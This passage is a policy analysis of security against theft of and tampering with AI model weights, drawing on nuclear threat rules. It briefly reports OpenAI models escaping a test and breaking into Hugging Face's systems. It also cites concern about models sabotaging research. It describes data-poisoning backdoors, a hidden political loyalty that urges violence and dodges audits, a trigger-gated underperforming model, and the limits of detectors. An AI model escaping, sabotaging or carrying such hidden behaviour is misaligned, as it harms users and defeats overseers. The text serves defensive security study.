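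The Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The AI Act binds all five companies whether or not they signed, and signing the Code does not by itself prove that a developer complies with the Act. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

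These powers make the EU's arrangement stronger than a company's own promise. If a developer prepared only for amateur attackers, the Commission could argue that its protection was not "adequate", whatever security goal the developer had set. But the developer could reply that nobody had told it which attackers to prepare for. The chapter is still much less exact than a DBT, although CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

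### State laws in America

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), large developers must publish a risk framework and report safety incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

The framework must explain how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". That wording covers both tampering and theft, by insiders or outsiders, but it does not distinguish between attackers as different as a student and a spy agency. The state does not approve the framework or test the defences. However, its attorney general can sue a company for breaking its own published framework, so vague commitments carry less legal risk for the company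 than exact ones.

The duty to report incidents is narrow too. A company has to report the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury. If thieves copy a model in March and someone uses it to hurt people in September, the state may not learn of the theft for six months. To keep a threat description up to date, a regulator would need to know about thefts when they happen.

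New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version required protection against unauthorised access "including by sophisticated actors", a phrase about as vague as the "well-resourced" attackers in company policies. The governor signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Companies have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

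Illinois followed in July 2026 with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, whose disclosure requirements take effect on January 1, 2027. Mills reports that the act also includes third-party audits. These are useful because an auditor can check whether a company does what it has promised. But a company that has promised only to stop less capable thieves can pass the audit and still be an easy target for others.

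The 10^26 threshold is a poor guide to which models need protection because it measures the computation used to train a model, not the harm a thief could do with it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a rate of progress at which the computation needed to match a given model halves every eight months. At that rate, developers could match a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations about 13 months later, using fewer than 10^26. California's law would not cover the second model, even though it would be just as useful to a thief.

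### Federal action in 2026

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2 lists protecting American intellectual property from "theft by adversaries" among its aims. It does not describe these adversaries further or require developers to guard their weights. It mainly offers a voluntary review, in which a developer gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government's access is subject to rules on confidentiality, cyber security and insider risk.

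The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems for the review could attract attackers. It adds that the review could miss important models if major developers decline to take part. A DBT for model weights would have to apply to everyone who holds a copy, including government agencies.

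A presidential memorandum signed three days later offers companies practical help. LexBlog's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) lists joint mock attacks, better physical and cyber security for data centres, and the intelligence-sharing and vetting described earlier. Only "willing" companies take part, and the memorandum sets no penalty for refusing.

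The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework for its voluntary reviews in early August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) noted on October 13 that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who could read it. The public therefore can't tell whether the framework describes an attacker. The NRC also keeps parts of its DBT secret, but it publishes the operators' legal duties, which a court can review.

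Conner, a critic of the administration, also wrote the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), where he argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only because the Commerce Department had shown what it could do to a developer. On June 12, the department required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring two models, Mythos and Fable, after someone reportedly found a way around their safeguards that could expose their hacking abilities. Mills describes the licence requirement as the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to model weights. The department lifted the controls on June 30.

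The licence requirement also applied to transfers to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not exclude only foreign users at short notice, so it switched both models off worldwide. As a security measure, the requirement was quick and enforceable but very blunt, because it sorted people by nationality. It would have blocked a trustworthy Canadian engineer but not an American paid by a foreign intelligence service.

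Two bills in Congress would make government tests compulsory. The American AI Security Act, introduced by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler on September 18, would require developers to give the NSA full access to powerful models before release. The agency would examine whether the models could help with cyber-attacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The ATOMIC Act, from Representatives Celeste Maloy and Sara Jacobs, would have the Department of Energy's laboratories test models for nuclear risks. KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026) reports that the bill's list of "AI nuclear incidents" includes unauthorised access or manipulation by a foreign adversary or a foreign terrorist organisation. This is the closest any of these federal texts comes to naming an attacker, but the list classifies incidents and does not specify what developers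 must withstand.

Tests like these measure what a person could do by misusing a model. A regulator needs that information to decide how much protection the weights should have, but it doesn't show how well they are guarded. Neither bill, as these accounts describe them, would have the testers try to steal the model.

In September, the Senate was considering a more general duty. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary would be able to request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Like the EU's "adequate", "reasonable" doesn't specify which attackers developers must defend against, and a lock that is reasonable against a burglar would not stop an army. The following day, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders, urging them to have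 the government, not the companies, set binding standards and to require independent audits.

The White House chose another voluntary agreement. On September 29, several technology companies pledged to adopt internal controls, external audits and supervision by their boards. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Steinbock (2026), in *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks*, objects that it has no effective means of enforcement.

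Some of the pressure for binding rules comes from the industry. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to require developers, the services that host models, and the businesses and people who use them to secure the systems they control. OpenAI had reason to raise the subject, since its own models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Including hosting services is sensible because a thief can take the weights from whichever company guards its copy least well.

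### A scale borrowed from nuclear safety

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned document from 2026, is the proposal that draws most openly on nuclear practice. It calls for federal agencies to sort AI models into hazard levels and set the safeguards for each, the way the Department of Energy categorises nuclear hazards and health authorities set biosafety levels for laboratories. NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would publish the levels within six months. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks and loss of control over AI.

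Federal examiners would work inside the companies, with full access to models and facilities. They would test whether each model's safeguards matched its risk and protected it from theft and misuse. This would be closer supervision than most nuclear plants get for their computer systems, which are inspected every three years. The document describes civil liability for companies that conceal serious risks or recklessly ignore warnings, but mainly for AI in military and intelligence work. It does not specify what would happen to a commercial developer whose examiner found the model weights badly protected.

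A hazard level is also only half of what a DBT provides. It describes how bad the consequences could be, but the examiner still needs to know who might try to cause them. Nuclear regulators use information about both the consequences and the potential attackers.

AI regulators could connect the two with RAND's attacker classes. With three hazard levels, for example, a developer could protect a model at the lowest level with ordinary commercial security, one at the middle level against a ten-person criminal team (OC3), and one at the highest level against a state operation with 100 people (OC4). The examiner could then test the developer's security against a definite standard. If the government thought a private company could not defend against the state operation, it would have to say so and decide who would provide the remaining protection.

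### RAND's four models of regulation

Mitch and colleagues worked out in more detail who could run such a system. They drew on existing American security rules, seven sets by their text's count and eight by their table's, including those for the electricity grid and defence contractors. Their four models for AI are:

| Model | Who runs it | Who checks | What follows failure | Expected security | Burden on industry |
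|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory standards (SAFE-AI) | A new institute in the Commerce Department | Government inspectors and testers | Correction plans, rising penalties, suspension of operations | High | High |
| Authorisation to sell to the government | The General Services Administration | Independent assessors | Loss of authorisation | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium | Independent auditors | Loss of the certificate, public disclosure | Medium to low | Low |
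| Voluntary cooperation | Each company | No common check | No penalty | Low | Low |

The last two columns are Mitch and colleagues' judgements. SAFE-AI is the only one of the four with goals for protection against foreign states. Under SAFE-AI, developers would register their models, assess their own security and submit quarterly risk reports. The institute would assign each model to a risk tier, based partly on the computing power used to train it. Employees who reported violations would have legal protection.

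The first argument for the lighter models is the lack of past accidents, which Mitch and colleagues point out. If the danger turns out to be small, SAFE-AI would have needlessly slowed research and kept out small companies. Leading developers also have the money and technical skill to improve their security, and they already have some reason to do so because they want to protect their trade secrets. Finally, people may follow a standard more conscientiously if they helped to write it.

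These are good reasons to spare small developers and less capable models, but they are weaker for a model that a foreign state badly wants. A company weighs the cost of security against its own losses from a theft, not against the losses of others whom the thief might use the model to attack. Mitch and colleagues add that a company may spend less on security if it believes its competitors are doing the same.

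A voluntary scheme also has to remain worthwhile for developers. Suppose that protection against a state costs a developer $500 million a year, while government contracts earn it $200 million in profit. If the government made that protection a condition of its contracts, the developer would be better off financially without them. The government could require less protection, but then the scheme would no longer protect against states. Developers can't opt out of a compulsory rule, though they will still lobby to weaken it.

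The lighter approaches could be useful as a first step. The government could put security conditions in its contracts without waiting for Congress, and a consortium could set basic technical standards for a later law to adopt. The danger is that these measures will be treated as sufficient and no stronger requirements will follow.

### Should the rule list measures or describe an attacker?

SAFE-AI would mix prescriptive rules with rules about outcomes. The two lighter schemes with formal standards would rely more on lists of measures. The EU's Code also mixes the two approaches. It includes particular measures, but its preamble recognises that a company may find a more efficient way to get an equal or better result. To show this, however, the company has to compare both methods against the same attacker, and the Code lets the company choose that attacker.

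Lists of required security measures have advantages for AI. A company that has never dealt with spies may not know where to start, and a regulator with few specialists can check whether a company meets a list faster than it can judge a whole defence. Some items are also hard to argue against whichever plausible attacker a company plans for, such as a ban on letting every employee download the weights.

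But a list of required measures can become inadequate even if developers follow it. Suppose a regulator makes the speed limit from the earlier example compulsory. Copying two terabytes of weights then takes about 23 days, so security staff who need three days to notice a theft can stop it in time. A year later, the developer builds an equally capable model that takes up only 200 gigabytes. A thief could copy that one in about 2.3 days, before anyone noticed, and the developer would still be obeying the limit and would pass an inspection.

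A performance-based rule would instead require the developer to stop a specified kind of thief before they had copied out a usable part of the model. The developer would have to notice that its new, smaller model could be stolen faster, and could then either slow the connection further or detect thefts sooner. The drawback is that someone has to check the developer's reasoning. The arithmetic is easy for a single connection, but nobody can calculate how far a team of hackers would get in a whole company network, and a mock attack gives only a partial answer.

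If a government chose the flexible rule, AI developers would probably adopt an existing list of measures, such as one of RAND's or the draft SL5 standard. Nearly every American nuclear plant did this for cyber security, adopting the same template of 147 controls because the regulator had already accepted it. The AI regulator should plan for this by requiring a short set of basic measures from every developer, describing the attacker for the most dangerous models, and making each developer explain every year why its measures would still stop that attacker. The explanation would matter most after a change like the smaller model, which a list written the year before could not have covered.

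## Separate threat baselines for stealing a model and for tampering with it

American nuclear law treats sabotage of a site and theft of nuclear material as separate threats, although it assumes almost the same attackers for both. The distinction matters for AI too, because defences that prevent a model from being copied may do nothing to stop someone from secretly altering it.

### Why the nuclear rule has two threats

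The current regulation, eCFR's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, lists the attackers' attributes twice, once for sabotage and once for theft, with hardly any changes. One difference is that saboteurs can use vehicles to get close to "vital areas", which hold the equipment that keeps a plant safe. The theft list doesn't mention these areas.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission generally applies the theft threat only to the most sensitive fuel factories, not to power reactors. A reactor's fresh fuel is not enriched enough for a weapon, and its spent fuel is too radioactive to handle safely. The theft threat covers a "formula quantity" of weapons-usable material, which is at least 5,000 grams according to FindLaw, a legal website. Each gram of plutonium counts as 2.5 grams toward that total, so 2,000 grams of plutonium is enough.

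The attackers' goal also affects how much time the guards have. In the earlier example with three sensors, the attackers reached the vault door with three minutes of work left, and the guards needed six minutes to arrive. If the attackers are saboteurs, they finish when their explosives go off, so detection at the vault door comes too late. If they are thieves and need four more minutes to carry the material out, they have seven minutes left at the vault door, and the guards can catch them as they leave. The third sensor now detects them early enough, so the probability of interruption rises from 80% to 98% with the same doors and guards.

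A fuel factory can also search people for stolen material on their way out, but this would not stop a saboteur. Guards have to keep saboteurs from reaching the target.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2026 proposal defines more precisely what a saboteur has to achieve. Equipment would form an "achievable target set" only if attackers within the DBT could disable it, nobody could repair or limit the damage before radiation escaped, and the result would be an irreversible release above set limits.

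### Copying, altering and halting

For an AI developer, sabotage includes halting a data centre as well as tampering with a model. Nevo lists theft, malicious modification and sabotage as three separate dangers.

Stealing a model and tampering with it require different kinds of access. A thief needs read access to the weights and a way to get them out. Someone who alters a finished model needs write access, which a developer can give to far fewer people and programs than read access. Unlike a nuclear saboteur, who has to get into the facility, someone who poisons training data may need no access to the developer's systems, because the developer collects the data and brings it inside.

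Theft doesn't change the weights, so the developer has to look for it in network traffic and access records. Altering a finished model leaves a lasting change in the file. To detect it, the developer can calculate a checksum, a short code that changes if any number in the file changes, and compare it with the original every day. But a checksum can't reveal poisoned training data, because the model has already learned the hidden behaviour by the time the developer calculates the first checksum. If an attack halts a data centre, the staff will notice immediately.

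A developer can't retrieve a stolen copy of a model. After tampering, it can return to an earlier version or train the model again, although it can't undo what the altered model has already done for customers. An attack that halts a data centre is often easier to recover from, because the developer can restart training from a saved checkpoint. Such an attack might not count as successful sabotage under the standard in the NRC's proposal.

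The likely attackers differ as well. People steal a model to use or sell it, so the thieves could be competitors, criminals or foreign states. An attacker who tampers with a model wants to influence what it does for others. A foreign state might plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions, and save it for a war. Nevo points out that the backdoor wouldn't affect the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little financial reason to look for it.

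Some models need only one of the two baselines. If a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody needs to steal them, but tampering before publication could harm any hospitals or software companies that build on the model. Like a power reactor, such a model needs protection mainly against sabotage. An unreleased model with dangerous abilities needs protection against both theft and tampering.

### Filling in the form twice

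Suppose a developer has an unreleased model whose weights take up one terabyte. It has also bought 100,000 sample conversations from a supplier for fine-tuning, a later round of training that shapes how the model answers. The table fills in the unarmed column of the IAEA's form once for theft and once for tampering. It omits the physical rows because these attackers never enter the building. The entries are illustrations, not estimates of real attackers.

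| Entry | Theft | Tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Copies at least a tenth of the weights, at once or in small amounts | Gets a backdoor into the released model |
| Number | 10 | 3 |
| Funding | High | Low |
| Insider support | Passive | None |
| Tactics | Stealth | Stealth |
| Planning skills | Knows the network's layout | Knows which data the developer buys |
| Software tools | Malware, including their own | Standard tools |
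| Expertise | Deceiving staff, writing new tools | Knows how developers fine-tune models |
| Influence on the supply chain | No | Yes, one data supplier |
| Persistence | Long-term | A single attempt |

For theft, the developer can start with the time it takes to send the model file. One terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes about 2.2 hours to send at one gigabit (a billion bits) per second, but about 2.5 years over a connection limited to 100 kilobits per second.

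The thieves in the table are persistent, so the developer assumes that its staff might need 30 days to notice them. Sending a tenth of the file in 30 days takes about 309 kilobits per second. To guard against theft, the developer therefore requires that all the connections out of the area that holds the weights together carry no more than 300 kilobits per second. If the staff could reliably notice the thieves within 15 days, the developer could allow twice that speed.

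### What an outbound limit can and cannot do

A physical limit on data transfer speed works against both skilled and unskilled thieves. This is a big advantage because regulators find it hard to specify a hacker's skill.

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage uses such limits to argue against people who think protecting AI from state hackers is impossible or not worth it. Weights are large, and he observes that almost nobody, including most of a company's own researchers, needs direct access to them. A developer could therefore let questions in and answers out while keeping the weights inside. He suggests allowing only approved types of question and answer, up to a daily volume limit, and reviewing anything else.

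A limit on outgoing data is harder to apply to a popular model, because it sends out so many answers. If each conversation produces 50 tokens a second and a token takes up four bytes, a limit of 300 kilobits per second allows roughly 190 conversations at once. That may be enough for testing an unreleased model. A service with a million simultaneous conversations would need 1.6 gigabits per second, and a thief could send the whole terabyte through that connection in less than an hour and a half. An intruder could also try to disguise pieces of the weights as answers. The developer of a commercial model therefore has to check the content of outgoing data as well as its volume.

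Thieves can also get around the limit by using a connection that the developer forgot to restrict, or by persuading someone to carry a disk out. If they can run programs where the weights are stored, they might shrink the file by storing each number less precisely. At a quarter of the size, the file would take less than eight months to send at 100 kilobits per second, instead of 2.5 years. The limit also doesn't stop distillation or the theft of ideas, and Brundage doubts that companies can afford to protect most of their algorithmic secrets.

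A limit on outbound data is useless against tampering because the harmful data travels inwards. That data can also be very small. The poisoned text in one recent experiment would take about two minutes to send at 100 kilobits per second.

### How small a tampering attack can be

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to plant a backdoor, which was meant to make the models produce gibberish after a certain phrase and behave normally otherwise. The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 documents, but not with 100.

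The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this did not weaken the effect. For the largest, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which for the largest models would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. They taught Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. The number of poisoned examples mattered most, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

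The experiment does not show that 250 documents would corrupt a leading commercial model. Such models are much larger than those in the experiment, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the later training that makes a model helpful and safe. In a related experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor.

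More complicated behaviour probably takes more data to train. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, gave models a secret loyalty to one politician. If a user held extreme views that would benefit this politician, the model encouraged the user to act on them, for example through violence or sabotage. Otherwise it behaved like a normal assistant. Training this behaviour took about 60,000 invented conversations, compared with fewer than 1,000 examples for a simple backdoor with a fixed phrase and response.

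The attacker in the table's tampering column, a group of three people with little money, could therefore plausibly plant a simple backdoor. Giving a model a subtle loyalty would probably require control over much of the fine-tuning data, which suggests a stronger attacker or one with access inside the company.

### How hard a backdoor is to find

Lamerton and Roger's models showed the loyalty in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it, but at most once in 40 conversations when the user didn't hold extreme views. An ordinary test would therefore probably miss it.

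The researchers also tried five ways of questioning the models without looking inside them. None worked until the questions named the politician, even when the questioner knew what kind of user would trigger the loyalty. With the politician's name, the best technique succeeded in 17% of attempts on one model, and several techniques still found nothing. When an automated auditor knew both the politician and the trigger, the smallest untampered model looked loyal in 70% of the audits, more often than the tampered version did. An auditor therefore needs an untampered model for comparison.

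*ToxScreen* (2026), a set of tests for poisoned models, likewise treats the defender's knowledge as decisive. It assumes that defenders know which harmful behaviour they fear but not what triggers it. Under this assumption, a simple search through tokens recovered triggers that a more elaborate method missed. Some poisoned models also had unusual scores on tests of truthfulness or became easier to trick into breaking their safety rules, either of which could alert a developer to a problem.

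A government's threat description could supply some of this knowledge. Suppose an auditor has to consider 50 possible beneficiaries and 100 possible triggers, and needs 20 test conversations for each combination, or 100,000 in total. If intelligence agencies can narrow the list of beneficiaries to five likely ones, the auditor needs only 10,000. But the attacker may be working for someone who isn't on the list.

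Developers can also look inside their own models, which Lamerton and Roger didn't try. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code in a model's files, which malware scanners can look for, from behaviour that the model has learned. To detect learned behaviour, Microsoft built a scanner that requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or the harmful response. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 models with a fixed harmful response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. These results are good, but the clean sample is small, and a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have about a 25% chance of getting all 13 right. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and the scanner was less reliable when the harmful response varied.

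Some triggers contain no single phrase that a scanner could find. One of the test models in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) quotes the villain Voldemort when a user writes obsessively about Harry Potter, but not when a user only mentions the books. Another model answers multiple-choice questions almost at random unless the prompt contains its trigger, so a safety test could badly underestimate what it can do.

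A developer may be able to detect a backdoor when it activates, even without knowing its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes detectors that used a model's internal activity to identify almost perfectly when it was about to misbehave, although only in models that researchers had built for the purpose. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at the French institute Inria studied models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. They could tell triggered prompts from others almost perfectly by the models' internal activity, but they knew the triggers beforehand, which a developer would not. The features that revealed the trigger also did not always control the behaviour, so a developer that can detect a backdoor may still not know how to remove it.

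### A requirement against tampering

Since a backdoor is hard to find in a finished model, the hypothetical developer should try to catch the poisoned data before training. Lamerton and Roger had a small AI model rate 100 random conversations from their training data by how worrying they seemed. When about 3% of the data was poisoned, one of the three conversations it rated most worrying was poisoned, which would be enough to start an investigation.

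The attackers in the table might need to poison only 250 of the supplier's 100,000 conversations, or 0.25%. A random sample of 100 would miss every poisoned conversation about 78% of the time. To guard against tampering, the developer must therefore screen every conversation from the supplier before using any of them.

Even a poor filter could be useful. If it recognised only 1% of the poisoned conversations, it would have about a 92% chance of catching at least one of the 250, provided its mistakes were independent. They may not be, because the attackers probably wrote all 250 in a similar way. If the filter also wrongly flagged one clean conversation in 1,000, the staff would have about 100 false alarms to read, which is a few days' work.

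The amount of screening depends heavily on whether the form says that attackers can also plant text on public websites. If the government assumed they could, the developer would have to screen its web data too, and the same filter would raise about 260,000 false alarms across 260 million documents. Lamerton and Roger also warn that newer methods can hide an influence in data that looks harmless, and a filter that checks the text might not catch this. The developer should therefore keep a copy of the model from before the fine-tuning, so that it can start again if it discovers a problem later.

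Assuming nearly the same attackers for both goals, as the NRC does, would work poorly for this developer. If the description included only the ten well-funded hackers, the developer could put all its effort into its network and never read the supplier's data. The hackers should appear under both theft and tampering, because once they reach the weights they may be able to change them as well as copy them. The tampering baseline should also include the three people at the supplier, so the developer would need a filter against them as well as checksums against the hackers.

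## Insiders in nuclear plants and researchers with broad access

The ten hackers in the theft example had help only from a passive insider, who described the developer's network to them. An active insider could switch off the developer's defences, or copy the weights without outside help. Nuclear operators have had to plan for such insiders for decades. AI developers employ many researchers who work with weights or training code every day.

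### What the nuclear rules assume

The American DBT gives examples of both kinds of inside help. An active insider may "facilitate entrance and exit", "disable alarms and communications" or take part in a violent attack, while a passive one may "provide information". The rule lists "an internal threat" separately, so an operator must also prepare for an employee who acts alone. Before 2007, the rule added that this threat could be an employee "in any position", which would include the head of security.

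The DBT doesn't specify how operators should choose or watch their staff. When people commented on the screening of plant workers in 2006, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said the subject was outside the scope of the DBT rule because screening is a protective measure, not a characteristic of the attacker. Other regulations cover screening.

The IAEA's separate guide on insiders, *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2020), attributes their advantage to access, authority and knowledge. A maintenance worker may have access to a pump, a shift manager has the authority to order someone to turn it off, and an engineer knows which pump matters. Insiders can also wait for a good moment or steal a little at a time. The guide recommends preventive measures, which reduce the number of people who could do harm and their opportunities, and protective measures, which detect and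 stop someone who has already begun.

### How one active insider changes a design

In the invented plant with three sensors, the guards interrupted the attackers 80% of the time, assuming the alarm room staff were honest. If the operator who assesses the alarms works with the attackers and dismisses every alarm as false, the probability of interruption falls to zero, and better sensors would not raise it. If a second operator in another room sees the same alarms, the probability returns to 80%, unless the two operators are working together. American power plants have two alarm stations for this kind of reason.

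Operators also separate duties. For example, the person who issues access badges doesn't control the list of people entitled to them. A two-person rule requires two authorised people to be present for a sensitive task. Each must know enough to recognise when the other is doing something wrong, so having an accountant watch an engineer adjust a valve would add very little security.

American operators check a person's identity, past jobs, credit and criminal record and require a psychological assessment before letting them enter the protected parts of a power plant without an escort. Supervisors and colleagues must then report worrying changes in behaviour, a practice called behavioural observation. Under the fitness-for-duty rules, operators also test staff for drugs and alcohol, with enough random tests each year to cover at least half the workforce. These tests can identify someone who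 is unfit to work or easy to blackmail, but they would not detect a sober employee with a political motive.

### The sabotage at Doel

On August 5, 2014, someone at the Doel nuclear plant in Belgium opened a valve and drained about 65,000 litres of lubricating oil from the turbine of the Doel 4 reactor. The turbine overheated and the reactor shut down automatically. No radiation escaped, because the turbine was in the non-nuclear part of the plant. But the reactor stayed off for more than four months, and estimates of the cost exceeded €100 million.

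Investigators treated the incident as sabotage by an insider but never publicly identified a culprit, so it is unknown what the motive was or whether the person had help. The operator later installed more cameras and required people to enter some areas in pairs. A second person might have prevented the sabotage, and a record of who was with whom would at least have left the police with fewer suspects.

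The authorities also discovered that a contractor who had inspected welds at Doel until 2012 had gone to fight in Syria. No known evidence connects him with the sabotage, which happened after he left. He had passed a background check, but a check can't predict what someone will believe three years later.

### Who can reach a model

In a talk in May 2025, Thiergart said some researchers' laptops still held model weights, although she expected developers to move all weights into data centres. She informally estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and working towards SL3, the first of RAND's levels intended to stop insiders.

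Researchers have good reasons to want broad access. To study how a model reaches its answers, they have to look at its internal activity, usually by running the weights with special software. Engineers may need to inspect a training run that fails overnight. Safety researchers retrain models to see whether dangerous behaviour returns. People who write training code can also influence a model without opening the file that holds its weights, so guarding only that file does little to prevent tampering.

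Anthropic (2026) still publishes a list of security measures that it planned in October 2024 and called non-binding. Employees would lose permanent, high-privilege access to the model weights. To get temporary access, they would have to give a reason, confirm their identity with a hardware device and obtain a colleague's approval. Other people would review changes to important code, and researchers would get tools that let them work without touching the weights directly. Anthropic also planned to plant fake weights as bait for thieves. These plans closely resemble the nuclear industry's two-person rules and separated duties.

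The risk of insider theft grows with the number of people who have access. If 200 employees can each copy the weights alone, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of trying to, the chance that at least one tries within a year is about 18%. With 20 such employees, it is about 2%. If each of the 20 also needs approval from a colleague who catches nine out of ten bad requests, the chance of a successful theft falls to about 0.2%. Nobody knows the real rate, but if it is low, cutting the number of people with access by 90% cuts the risk by roughly 90%.

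### The Ding case

The best-documented insider theft at an AI company involved technical documents, not model weights. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that combines thousands of them into a supercomputer. During the same period, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. He downloaded the documents to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

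In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On August 20, the judge threw out the espionage counts because there was too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He upheld the trade secret counts, which each carried up to ten years in prison. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that the judge sentenced Ding on September 1 to one year minus one day in prison. Ding must also pay a $2,500 fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution.

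Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that in October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him.

Whom a thief intended to help matters in court, but a threat description can ignore it because the documents left Google either way. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The copying still went on for about 11 months, which should worry other developers, because a better-organised insider would presumably be harder to catch.

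A check before hiring would probably not have helped, because the thefts began three years after Ding arrived, when a Chinese company was recruiting him. A rule on outside jobs, with someone responsible for enforcing it, would have been more relevant. A slow outgoing connection would not have made much difference either. At 3,000 characters a page, 2,000 pages take up about six megabytes as plain text. A connection of 100 kilobits per second would take 2.5 years to send a terabyte of weights, but it could send those pages in eight minutes.

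### Anthropic leaves some insiders out

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), effective May 14, widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

In the IAEA's terms, the definition of a "sophisticated" insider was based on access and ignored knowledge. It included anyone who had lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who could request temporary access to them. A careless engineer with the right permissions therefore counted as sophisticated. The standard also covered "basic" insiders, such as a highly skilled hacker in the accounts department.

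Anthropic gave a reason for each of the two dangers that triggered the standard. The first danger was that a model might help people with basic scientific training make biological or similar weapons. Anthropic argued that this danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a widely shared trick for bypassing its safeguards was more likely to cause this than theft. The few employees able to steal the model therefore added little to the risk. The second danger was a model that could do the work of a junior AI researcher. Here the company was mainly worried about sabotage by the model itself, which doesn't require theft.

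Critics objected to both the reasoning and the timing. Thieves might steal a model for its commercial value and then let it spread to many users after all. A model that speeds up AI research could also be dangerous if a less careful developer obtained it. And the standard had to suffice until models reached the next threshold, and by then they could be far more capable than the first model it protected.

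The critics also pointed out that Anthropic had not published how many people the exclusion covered. "Systems that process model weights" could mean a few servers or most of the research computers, and some of the people with access might not work for Anthropic. In the example above, increasing the number of people from 20 to 200 raised the chance of an attempt each year from 2% to 18%. Anthropic could have published a rough number without helping a thief much.

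Anthropic activated the standard for Claude Opus 4 eight days after the change. Some critics suspected that the company had lowered the requirement because it could not meet the old one. The timing is consistent with that but doesn't prove it, and Anthropic did publish the change and its reasons, describing the revision as minor.

The argument about weapons is reasonable for a model that only just crosses the threshold. The exclusion is harder to reconcile with the rest of the standard, which was still meant to provide strong protection against criminal gangs and corporate spies. Such groups often break in by taking over an employee's account. If one engineer acting alone can copy the weights, so can a gang that has stolen the engineer's login. To stop the gang, a developer must limit what a single account can do, which also limits what the engineer can do.

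The state is also poorly placed to deal with insiders who are left out of the design basis threat. An air force can shoot down a missile that a plant's guards can't stop, but a government can't easily monitor who opens which file inside a private company. It can help with vetting and warn the company about recruitment by foreign spies, though the company still has to control access itself.

The 2025 wording is no longer Anthropic's policy. The current version, 3.4, has an appendix of notes on the old safety levels.

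### AI agents with authorised access

An AI agent that writes code or runs experiments for a developer has access, authority and knowledge, like a human insider. The draft SL5 standard and Thiergart both treat AI models as possible insiders, and Thiergart calls them "novel types of insider threats". She thinks strong containment could gain time, but she doesn't think it could hold a superintelligent system indefinitely.

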